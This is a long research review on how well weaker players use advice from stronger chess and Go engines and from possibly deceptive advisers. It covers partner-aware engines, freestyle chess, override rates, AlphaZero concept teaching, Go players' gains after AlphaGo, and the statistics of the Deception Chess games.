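
Each new senior teamed up with Maia and played 1,000 to 10,000 games against a team of Leela and Maia. The table shows the share of points each team won and how the senior did against Leela in ordinary chess. As a check, Hamade and colleagues also tried Maia itself as the senior.

| Senior | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
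|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three new seniors were better partners than Leela, though each lost badly to it when playing alone. The tree agent rarely scored against Leela in ordinary chess, yet it was the best in the brain role. A good partner needs to be strong and also to predict what the junior is likely to do. Maia's results rule out the simplest explanation, that a weak player just needs a partner closer to its own level.

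The expector gave up a little on its own moves to gain more on its junior's. In the tag-team games, each of its moves reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its junior's moves lost 3.37 points on average, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior.

Part of that difference came from making the opposing junior's task harder. Hamade and colleagues tested a version of the expector that looked only for moves to which the other team's junior would reply badly. It scored 62.5%, while a version that only tried to make things easier for its own partner scored 57.0%. Both beat Leela. The 57.0% is more relevant for a judge whose opponent doesn't fall into traps. In hand and brain, the tree agent's choice of piece also made its own hand's moves slightly worse on average, but it won by causing larger mistakes on the other side.

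#### What a hint is worth

Hand and brain comes closer to advice, since the junior makes the final decision. It also shows how honest advice can do harm when it is incomplete. With Leela as the brain, Maia would have played Leela's move without a hint on 44% of turns. On another 15%, Leela's move differed from Maia's but used the same type of piece, so the hint changed nothing. On 20% of turns, the hint led Maia to Leela's move, which saved 5.4 percentage points on average. On the remaining 21%, Maia switched to the named piece but moved it to the wrong square. Those moves were 2.0 points worse on average than the ones Maia would have played without a hint.

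Maia with Leela's hints scored 60% against Maia playing alone, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 70 points. Leela is nearly 2,000 points stronger than Maia, so the hints gave Maia very little of that extra strength. A judge who copied complete moves from Leela would gain the whole difference. The 70-point figure is uncertain because Maia chose its moves partly at random, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

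#### Knowing the partner

The new seniors depended on having a fairly accurate model of their partner. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the juniors with a stronger Maia, which imitates players rated 1900, the tag-team score of the expector built for the weaker Maia fell from 66.5% to 53.0%. An expector built for the stronger Maia scored 65.5%. The tree agent built for the weaker Maia dropped to 41.5%, below Leela.

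Seniors built for the stronger junior did better when they met the weaker one, and beat Leela in both versions of the game. Hamade and colleagues suspect that a senior built for weak players takes risks to set traps, which backfire when the other junior sees through them. If they are right, an adviser who is unsure how good the judge is should err towards overestimating the judge's skill.

The partner's style also mattered. The expector built for Maia scored only 44.0% when paired with a weakened Stockfish that played about as well as the 1100 Maia but in a very different style. Hamade and colleagues got better results when they took 23 versions of Maia, each trained to imitate one Lichess player, and paired them with an expector built only for the general Maia nearest in rating. The expector's median score was 53.3%, and it beat Leela significantly in 18 of the 23 cases.

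No people played in these games. A person playing the hand could ask why the brain had named the bishop and might find the idea behind it, which Maia does not try to do. People also tire, and they lose confidence after a bad move. The experiments establish that the objectively best move can be the wrong one to leave to a weaker player, and that the harm is large enough to decide games between programs. Leela is still the better adviser as long as the judge can copy every move.

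### Whether a person adds anything to an engine

Hamade and colleagues designed their teams so that the weaker player was a handicap. Chess players have long hoped that a person and an engine together would instead play better than the engine alone. Garry Kasparov promoted this idea under the name Advanced Chess. In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Ten games between two players are too few to establish that the computers cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation, as people often claim. Because both players had a computer, the match also doesn't show how either would have done against an engine playing alone.

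The best-known story comes from freestyle chess, where a team may use any mixture of people and machines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online tournament in June 2005 against teams of strong grandmasters. Their US Chess Federation ratings were 1685 and 1398. The first prize was $10,000, according to the introduction to Stephen and Cramton's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*.

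Cramton would expect to score about one point in 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2500, so most of the team's strength must have come from the computers. The two amateurs may have been unusually good at deciding which computer to trust and which positions to examine for longer. If so, that is encouraging for oversight, because they managed advisers far stronger than themselves.

Another result from the tournament also fits this reading. Two versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra, one with 16 processors and one with 32, lost out to people with engines and failed to reach the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* adds that only the larger machine had any chance of qualifying, and that it had some human help. In the same month, ChessBase (2005) reported that Hydra had beaten Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½.

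But one of the two Hydras was running a version that its team had installed two days before the event and had not fully tested, according to the team's interview in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*. The amateurs' victory is also a single result that people remember because it was unexpected. If the eight quarter-finalists had been equally strong, each would have had a one in eight chance of winning. To show that Cramton and Stephen's judgement mattered, someone would have had to enter the same three computers under a fixed rule, such as playing the move that most of them preferred, and compare the results over many games. More open tournaments, such as the third one announced in ChessBase (2006), don't provide this comparison, because the teams differ in their hardware and software as well as their people.

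Engines have also become much stronger since 2005. Nakamura's 2014 loss to Stockfish suggests that by then even a very strong human could not make up for having a weaker program. The match doesn't show whether he could have improved on Stockfish's moves with Stockfish advising him.

Correspondence chess comes closest to testing this today. Players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. At the top level, almost all games now end in draws. Draws would be common if players only passed on their engines' moves, but also if they improved those moves slightly, since a slight improvement rarely turns a level position into a win. The few decisive games are also hard to interpret, because a player may lose by entering a move incorrectly or using weaker hardware. The draws do limit how much a person can be adding to the result, at least against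 an opponent with a good engine. A more precise answer would require organisers to enter an engine with no human operator, on the same hardware and with the same time.

### Accepting and rejecting advice that is sometimes wrong

A person improves on an engine only by overruling it in the right places, and this gets harder as the engine gets better. Suppose the adviser is wrong on a share e of the moves, and the judge rejects a share h of the wrong recommendations and a share f of the right ones. The share of rejections that are justified is

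eh / (eh + (1 − e)f).

If a judge rejects 80% of wrong recommendations and only 5% of right ones, about 84% of their rejections are justified when the adviser is wrong a quarter of the time. When the adviser is wrong on one move in a hundred, only about 14% are justified, even though the judge is just as perceptive.

No chess trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure these shares with people, but a trial on a different task gives some idea of them. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received AI advice that was wrong in 25% of trials. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart a little, but not well enough to benefit. Following the advice every time would have made them right in 75% of trials, while with their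 overrides they could have been right in at most about 64%.

If an adviser were wrong only 1% of the time and people's rejection rates stayed the same, about one override in 70 would be justified. People would presumably learn to override such an adviser less often. They would then reject good advice less often, but they would also catch fewer of the adviser's mistakes.

In the trial, changing how the advice was presented made participants more willing to accept it but no better at telling when it was wrong. In one condition, they accepted 67.8% of correct advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice. In another, they accepted 77.4% of correct advice and rejected 35.4% of wrong advice. An experimenter who counted only correct decisions would see an improvement, because most of the advice was correct, but the same change could be harmful with a deceptive adviser.

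Knowing the subject helps people somewhat in resisting wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with online crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only a wrong answer from the AI system, the crowd workers got the question wrong 75.5% of the time and the tutors 66.0%. Participants who received no AI suggestions went wrong significantly less often on the same questions, so the wrong suggestions still misled many tutors. When the AI system gave only its reasoning, the tutors were not significantly better than the crowd workers at avoiding its errors.

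The advisers in these trials make honest mistakes and are not far stronger than every human expert. In chess, the better remedy might be to give the judge more of the engine's knowledge, but no human expert can teach that knowledge because none has it.

### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero and teach it to some of the world's best players. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

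When AlphaZero's neural network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector v, a list of the same length, and measure how strongly the concept is present by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. To find a concept, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line that it considered and rejected. They look for a vector that gives a higher score to the chosen line at every step,

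v · z⁺ > v · z⁻,

where z⁺ holds the network's numbers for a position in the chosen line and z⁻ those for the matching position in the worse one. Among the vectors that meet this condition, they take the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and removes irrelevant information. For plans that prevent something instead of bringing it about, they reverse the inequality.

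Schut and colleagues searched for vectors in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves, because an idea that separates two such strong versions is unlikely to be basic. Most of the vectors were still useless for teaching, so they applied two filters.

For the first filter, they taught each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions where the concept applies. This student saw the stronger version's moves in some of these positions, then had to find the right moves in others. It learned much faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

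The other filter was meant to keep only ideas that are new to people. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each vector from the network's internal patterns when it processes AlphaZero's games, and again from its patterns for grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The novelty test is indirect because it depends on how AlphaZero's network represents human games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom appears in those games.

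#### The test and its scores

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four positions per concept in each phase. They first looked for the best moves unaided. Then they studied the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but without names or explanations of the concepts. Finally, they tried to solve new positions that used the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned positions to the first and last phases, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

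| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the positions shows what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop with 9.Be3, a natural move. AlphaZero first played 9.Bg5, and retreated the bishop to e3 only after Black attacked it with a pawn move to h6. The pawn move exposes Black's king, so the bishop's extra move is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before the lesson and two afterwards, and called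 the idea useful but "not natural".

The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how much that average could vary by chance, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. The total gain was 11 positions, with scores rising on eight concepts, staying the same on three and falling on two. Calculated across the 13 concepts, these results imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker evidence than the published figure implies.

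A more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. Other grandmasters could have spent the middle phase studying AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues made this kind of comparison with the machine student but not with people. Without a control group, the grandmasters could have improved by learning a general lesson, that the answer in this test tends to be a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They also mention that the positions may have differed in difficulty, and describe the study as a proof of concept.

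The grandmasters learned from moves and lines alone, whereas Das and Chernova's beginners did not clearly benefit from highlighted moves without reasons. This may be because grandmasters can often work out the purpose of a whole line, which beginners usually can't do from one highlighted square. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this, but if it is true, the players who most need reasons are also the least able to check them.

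The grandmasters also had good reason to treat AlphaZero's lines as correct. If Schut and colleagues had mixed in a few plausible lines that lose, they could have tested whether the grandmasters could tell a deep idea from a mistake. Schut and colleagues came closest to such a test when they asked for comments, and the grandmasters still found some of the ideas hard to spot after seeing the solutions.

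## Professional Go players after AlphaGo

The four chess grandmasters had one short course on AlphaZero's lines, while professional Go players have trained with superhuman engines for years. Archives record professional Go games going back many decades. A researcher can use a current engine to evaluate the moves in games from before and after superhuman engines appeared, and check whether the players' own moves improved.

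DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five games. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against the version that had beaten Ke.

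DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, so players could study its games but could not use it to analyze positions. They could do this with Leela, a program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, which adopted a similar method in a February 2017 update. Its successor, Leela Zero, came out on 25 October 2017. Pascutto wanted to understand how the method worked and had no interest in playing Go, so the timing of the releases did not depend on how well professionals were playing. This makes it easier to attribute a later change in their play to the engines. Tournament rules forbid engines during a game, so honest players can only use what they have learned beforehand.

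### Scoring a move

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored professional moves with KataGo, an open-source engine. For each move a player made, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The score is

quality = 100 − (W_engine − W_player),

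where both chances are percentages. Suppose the engine's move would give Black a 52% chance of winning and Black's actual move gives 49.5%. The difference is 2.5 points, and the move scores 97.5. A player who finds the engine's move scores 100.

A move that loses half a point scores 99.5, and one that loses 15 points scores 85. Counting how often players match the engine would miss this difference, because neither move matches.

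Game results can't replace this measure, because win rates and Elo ratings would not change if all professionals improved by the same amount. The percentages are an engine's estimates, though, and need some care. A loss of one point in the opening may not affect the result between two people who will both make larger mistakes later.

### Seventy years of moves

Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. The quality of the moves hardly changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, but rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

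They also measured how early each game diverged from every earlier game in the database. If an earlier game has the same first nine moves but none has the same first ten, the tenth move is the novel one. The novelty score is 60 minus that move's number, here 50, so an earlier divergence scores higher. Growth in the database pushes the score down over time, because a sequence has to run longer before it is new. But the score jumped after superhuman engines arrived.

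Shin and colleagues then compared the quality of novel moves with that of all other moves, before and after the engines arrived. Their estimates give the following averages, in percentage points relative to other moves before the engines:

| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Before the engines, novel moves were usually worse than other moves. Afterwards, they were only about 0.09 points worse.

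The figures give limited support to the idea, suggested by the paper's title, that novelty explains the improvement. Each game has only one novel move by this definition, so the extra improvement of 0.51 points applies to about one move in 60 and adds less than 0.01 points to an average gain of about 0.61. A new move might also help by leading to positions that the player has studied, but the comparison doesn't measure this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play.

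More novel play need not be more varied, since players can abandon the old openings early and still choose from a smaller set of ideas than before. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined professional games from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge of Go while reducing diversity.

### Separating the engines from everything else

A rise after 2016 could have other causes, such as better coaching or more prize money. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) looked for groups of players whom the engines should have affected to different degrees. They used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 games that 1,241 professionals played from 2015 to 2019.

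Before Leela's update of February 2017, players' moves were on average 2.47 points worse than the engine's best move. Afterwards the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30%. The improvement was gradual. In Choi and colleagues' fitted trend, the gain was only about 0.15 points in the spring of 2017 but about 1.3 points by the end of 2019, roughly half of the original gap. The timing also fits with Leela Zero's arrival in October 2017, since most of the gain came after it.

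Choi and colleagues had no record of who trained with an engine, so they used age as a proxy, expecting players under 27 to take up the new programs more readily than older ones. They subtracted the older group's improvement from the younger group's, which removes the effect of anything that helped both equally. The younger players improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more per move. Before the update, the difference between the groups had been stable.

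This comparison probably understates the full effect of engines, because many older players used them too. It would also be misleading if something else began to favour younger players in 2017, but a comparison between countries makes such a coincidence less likely. Players from China and South Korea improved significantly more than players from Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. On Google's index of searches for AlphaGo, China scored 100, South Korea 92 and Japan 4. One expert told Choi and colleagues that the Japanese regard Go as an art form, which may have slowed their adoption of engines.

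South Korea's compulsory military service provides the comparison that comes closest to measuring the effect of access to Go engines. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, studied about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. Conscripts serve for 18 to 24 months, mostly on their bases, with little free time and no computer powerful enough to run an engine well. Players outside the army made significantly better moves in most months after Leela Zero's release, while conscripts improved significantly in only one month.

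Conscripts also practise less and can enter at most about one tournament game a month. But that was already true before 2017, so it does not explain why only the other players started to improve then. Because the conscripts are a small group and play few games, their monthly figures are imprecise, and a small improvement might not reach statistical significance. The flat trend over the whole period is better evidence than the figures for single months.

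### Watching AlphaGo and questioning Leela Zero

The Korean data also show that professionals improved more once they could query a superhuman engine than when they could only see its moves. For 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee, they could study its games but had to guess at the purpose of its moves, and their own play barely improved. The clear improvement began after the release of Leela Zero, which they could query.

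Leela Zero displays the moves it searched, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation, but gives no explanation in words. A player who thinks another move is better can play it on the screen and see the reply that refutes it. Shin, Kim and Kim describe this as access to the engine's reasoning processes and conclude that people need it to learn from AI.

The conclusion is plausible, and it fits the trial by Das and Chernova in which highlighted moves alone did not clearly help weak chess players. But the two periods differ in more than access to reasoning. AlphaGo's published games were a fixed collection that lacked most positions from a professional's own games, while Leela Zero could evaluate any position as often as the player wanted. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give one group of players an engine that shows only its best move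 in every position.

Choi and colleagues tested whether a weaker engine would have had the same effect just by offering more practice. They looked for an improvement after a 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an older program, and found none. This rules out little, because Crazy Stone's rating was below 2000 and the best professionals' was around 3800. A professional would almost never lose to such an opponent, and so wouldn't be expected to learn much from it. An engine slightly weaker than the best humans would have been a better test.

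### Better openings

The improvement comes mostly near the start of the game. In the Korean data, it appears in each player's first 50 moves. The curves for the periods before and after Leela Zero overlap from the 51st move to the 140th.

Choi and colleagues found a similar decline. The younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves of a game but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies a gain of about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180.

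Some of the decline may come from the way play was measured. Once one side is almost certain to win, even a poor move hardly changes the chance of winning, so better play would not show up. This can't be the whole reason, because the Korean players' losses per move were largest between their 31st and 60th moves, and they still had plenty of room to improve just after that.

Choi and colleagues think engines help most in the opening because players are most uncertain then and previously relied on conventional wisdom. Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that middle-game positions are too complex and vary too much from game to game for players to learn as much from engines. A professional can study an opening once and use it for years, but the fights that follow seldom repeat. On either explanation, what the players learned did not carry over well to new, complicated positions.

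In the opening, the professionals especially reduced their serious mistakes. Choi and colleagues count a move as an error if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The number of errors fell by about a third, and the worst mistake in a game shrank by 22%. Professionals at all levels improved, but the weaker ones improved somewhat more. The loss per move fell by up to 49% among the lowest-ranked players and by up to 45% among the top tenth.

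### What could explain the gain

#### Memorised moves

A professional could play better openings by memorising the engine's moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested whether this explained the improvement in the 1950–2021 data. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left every known sequence by move 21. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's best line, where a memorised sequence would have run out.

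These tests rule out the simplest memorisation explanation, that players recite whole openings, but players may still be memorising shorter sequences. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner of the board and can use them whatever is happening in the other three, so a position can be new as a whole even when every corner is familiar. Players could also have memorised a move that differs from KataGo's first choice, if it was KataGo's second choice or if another engine recommended it.

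Shin and colleagues also tested whether engines had invented the new openings. They added to the database 600,000 moves from games an engine played against itself, and dated them just before superhuman engines arrived so that a human move repeating one of these games would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed. Players were therefore not just repeating a small stock of engine games, though 600,000 moves can cover only a tiny share of what players might have seen at home.

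#### Moves that please the scoring engine

Choi and colleagues scored the players with Leela Zero, a program that many of them had trained with. If Leela Zero overrates an opening and players copy it, their scores rise without their play getting better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves in games from the last 300 years increasingly agreed with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise since 2017. After Leela's update, agreement with Leela Zero's first choice also rose 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones.

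This concern is weaker because Choi and colleagues used a version of the engine from May 2020, later than any the players in their sample could have trained with, and it should have corrected some of the earlier versions' mistakes. Shin and colleagues also found the same rise with a different engine, KataGo. But both engines learned by playing against themselves with methods descended from AlphaGo Zero's, so they may favor some of the same moves.

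The best check would be a result that doesn't depend on any engine, such as who wins games. Choi and colleagues report that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019, as one would expect if the younger players had learned more. But the study assigned players to age groups once, as of February 2017, so in the later period the younger players were closer to their prime and the older ones further past it. The gap would probably have widened anyway. Choi and colleagues estimate that better opening moves account for only about 19% of the younger players' increased chance of winning.

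The doubt mainly concerns small differences. A gain of 0.756 points per move could partly reflect agreement on matters of taste, but a one-third fall in the number of moves that lose 10 points or more is much harder to explain that way.

#### Different players

Both research groups adjusted for the identity of each player, so their estimates measure changes in the same people's play. The rise in the average after 2016 is therefore not due to strong newcomers replacing weak players who retired.

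The same adjustment makes the flat period before 2016 harder to interpret. If every generation had entered the profession a little stronger than the last and then stayed at that level, the profession would have improved for decades, but the adjustment would have attributed all of that progress to differences between players and left the curve flat. The data show that established players began to improve after 2016, but they don't rule out that the profession as a whole had been improving since 1950.

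#### Cheating

Some professionals have consulted an engine during a game. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) mentions reports of cheating in professional matches, especially as more matches moved online during the pandemic. It also shows that the difference between a player's moves and an engine's can reveal an actual case of cheating.

Cheating is still a poor explanation for the general rise, because the games Choi and colleagues studied all date from before 2020. It explains the pattern within games even less well. The Korean professionals improved in the opening and then played as they had before, but a cheat has most to gain in the middle game, where people lose the most points per move, and has no reason to stop using the engine after the 50th move. Cheating could have raised the scores for 2020 and 2021 slightly.

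That leaves two serious explanations, better understanding and memory of local patterns, and the data can't fully separate them. Strong players may also use both together. A professional who remembers a corner sequence still has to decide whether it suits the rest of the board, and the improvement in replies to unexpected moves suggests that professionals now make such decisions better than they used to.

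### Training with an engine

Before 2017, professionals learned from books and old games, and reviewed their own games in groups. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, described the new routine in two interviews quoted by Choi and colleagues. In 2019 he said he had used an engine since 2017 to look at its suggestions, review other positions and predict his opponents' early moves. In 2021 he said engines had made the old group discussions almost meaningless. He counts a move as an error if it lowers his chance of winning from 60% to 40%, and as a critical mistake if the drop is from 80% to 20%.

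Since then, studying with engines has become normal. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, which covers games up to 2024, calls engines ubiquitous in serious study. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) describes them as part of professionals' daily training.

The engine gives these players a ground truth that their teachers never had, and they can check an opening against it within seconds. In the data from 1950 to 2021, the quality of the first ten moves rose slightly during the 1980s and then fell again. Shin and colleagues speculate that experts may have found better openings then, failed to see how good they were, and dropped them. If so, some professionals had the right answer and gave it up because nobody could confirm it.

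Professional Go players get advice from engines under very favourable conditions. The engines were built to find the best move, and nobody had tried to make them mislead the people who study them. A player who doubts a suggestion can spend a week on it, play out every objection, and check it with a second engine. A wrong conclusion reached at home does no harm until the player uses it in a game. By contrast, Max had to decide in minutes whether to believe Blake, and nem could not tell which of Willis's advisers was lying. The Go studies show how far honest advice can improve the moves people find for themselves, but none of the players had to work out whether an adviser wanted them to lose.

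### The remaining distance

After nine years of such training, professionals are still far weaker than the engines. *Opening strategies in the game of go* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5185. By the rating formula, a player rated 3900 could expect to score about six points in 10,000 games against it. The same caution applies to this estimate as to the one for Carlsen against Stockfish. According to Scientific American, the improvement after AlphaGo may be too small for people to beat superhuman engines consistently.

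Cerioli and colleagues study how much the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They use KataGo to predict which player will end up owning each point, then repeat the prediction many times, each time with a stone added at a random empty point. If the prospects of two groups of stones tend to change together, the researchers link the groups in a network. The link is stronger if the groups are close to each other or have few empty neighbouring points. They add areas that both sides still contest to the network in a similar way.

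The links form a matrix, and Cerioli and colleagues define the "tension" of the position as the largest eigenvalue of this matrix. Two groups joined by a link of strength w have a tension of w. Three groups all linked to one another with strength w have a tension of 2w, but two separate pairs have only w. Tension is therefore high when a move in one place affects many others at once.

Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Recent professionals come close to Leela Zero on this measure. But the rise began years before AlphaGo, in a period when Shin and colleagues found almost no improvement in move quality. Complicated positions alone therefore do not show that players have learned from superhuman engines.

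Professionals now reach positions much like an engine's, but they have not learned to handle them as the engines do. In games that either side could still win, human error rates rise steadily through the late middle game as unresolved fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals still make their mistakes in the part of the game where the Korean data showed no improvement.

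## How the skill gap and the number of games limit the results

The Go studies draw on millions of moves, but the only evidence on judges who play whole games with deceptive advisers is Alex's win and Max's loss. Each result counts for more if it would have been unlikely without useful advice, and we can roughly estimate that likelihood from the players' ratings.

### What one win and one loss are worth

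By Zane's rating estimates in *Deception Chess*, Alex alone would be expected to score about 0.09 per game against Komodo, and a judge playing at the advisers' level about 0.85. If draws are ignored, these are also the chances of winning. The win was therefore about nine times as likely if the advice raised Alex to the advisers' level as if it did nothing. Someone who thought these two explanations equally likely before the game should give the first a probability of about 90% afterwards.

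A single win can't provide much more than that. Even if the advice had made Alex a perfect player, the ratio would only be 11 to 1, and if it had made him just Komodo's equal, it would be 5.5 to 1. The ratings are also guesses, and within the ranges Zane gave, the ratio of nine could be anything from about 6 to 16. Aphyer thought Komodo had played much worse than expected, and if Komodo played that day like someone rated 1000 instead of 1250, the ratio drops to about 3.

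Max's loss, however, is evidence that the advice did not raise him to his advisers' level. At Komodo 10's official rating of 1400, a player as strong as his advisers would lose to it only about 5% of the time, while a beginner rated, say, 600 would lose 99% of the time. The loss was about 19 times as likely if the advice did nothing as if it raised Max to the advisers' level. Komodo's official rating was somewhat too high, and correcting it would make this ratio larger.

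A third explanation is blind following, in which the judge copies one randomly chosen adviser throughout and loses whenever that adviser is a liar. The table gives the probability of each result under all three explanations.

| Explanation | Alex wins | Max loses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice did nothing | 9% | 99% | 9% |
| The judge copied a random adviser | 28% | 68% | 19% |
| The judge played at the advisers' level | 85% | 5% | 5% |

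The results of the two games best fit a judge who copies a random adviser. Neither judge did this, and Alex describes comparing the recommended moves on every turn, but judges who could not recognise good advice could easily have produced the same results.

The table assumes that one explanation covers both games. Perhaps the advice helped Alex but not Max because only Max's advisers were too far above him in skill. Zane noticed that the liars seemed to have a much greater advantage in the second game, where the skill gap was wider. That difference would make both results likely, but Zane only saw the pattern after the games were over. Unlike Alex, Max was also unsure of the notation, felt short of time and didn't know there were two liars.

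### How many games would be enough

For a win rate near one half, the usual 95% margin of error after n games is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), so a margin of ten percentage points requires about 96 games. The first game took about two and a half hours, so 96 games of that length would take 240 hours. Each game occupies a judge and three advisers, for a total of 960 person-hours.

That would measure one combination of judge, advisers and opponent. To find out how much harm the liars do, the organisers would need another 96 games with three honest advisers, and the difference between the two win rates would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Studying four sizes of skill gap would take four times as many games. The games would also need many judges, because 96 games with Alex would mostly measure how good Alex is.

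A smaller experiment of ten games, which would take about 25 hours, could still detect a very good judge. With the ratings from the first game, a judge who copies a random adviser would win six or more of the ten games only about 4% of the time, while a judge who plays at the advisers' level would almost always do so. However, a judge with a 50% chance of winning each game, which is clearly better than copying at random, would reach six wins only 38% of the time.

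Single positions take less time than full games. A reader called nem spent 20 to 25 minutes on Willis's first debate, and at that pace a person could judge 96 positions in 32 to 40 hours. Whether a judge can tell from a single position which adviser is better depends on how chess skill works.

### Two models of chess skill

A LessWrong commenter proposed two simple models, both of which treat a game as about 30 small contests.

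In one model, the better player tends to choose a slightly better move each time, and these advantages add up. Over 30 moves, the total advantage is 30 times as large as on one move, but the random variation is only √30, or about 5.5, times as large. A lead of 300 rating points over a game therefore shrinks to about 55 points on a single move. A 300-point lead gives an expected score of 85%, while a 55-point lead gives only about 58%. A judge who could perfectly compare two recommended moves would then find the stronger adviser's move better only slightly more than half the time.

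In the other model, a move is either sound or a blunder. Two advisers of different strength recommend equally good moves most of the time, and on those moves the judge can't tell which adviser is stronger. On rare critical moves, one of them blunders, and the difference in strength is nearly as clear as it would be over a whole game.

The commenter had the impression that a player's worst move explains the result of a chess game better than the average quality of their moves. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) provides evidence for this from a study of cheating. Two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other while a third copy, rated 3190, could replace a few of White's moves. Keren averaged each result over a million games. One strong move at a random moment did not help White, who scored 0.512 with it and 0.515 without it. Five strong moves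 at random moments raised the score to 0.585.

Well-timed help raised the score far more. When the strong copy intervened only once it expected no greater gain from waiting, one move raised the score to 0.705 and two moves raised it to 0.822. If every move mattered about equally, timing would make little difference, so the blunder model fits these games better. It may fit people less well, because Stockfish plays below its full strength by choosing weaker moves at random, and Land considers the ways programmers weakened engines in past decades artificial.

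If the blunder model is roughly right for people too, judges need to recognise the few moves that matter and spend their time on those, rather than compare advisers on every move. Max failed to do this at move 22. In Keren's games the strong engine chose the moments, and a weak player would presumably choose them much less well. Under the model, a dishonest adviser would also benefit from waiting for such a moment. Keren tested only helpful moves, but if one good move at the right time helps so much, one bad move probably does similar damage.

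### A blind test with pairs of engines

The commenter also outlined an experiment that one person could run at home to measure how well a judge can tell a better adviser from a worse one when neither is lying.

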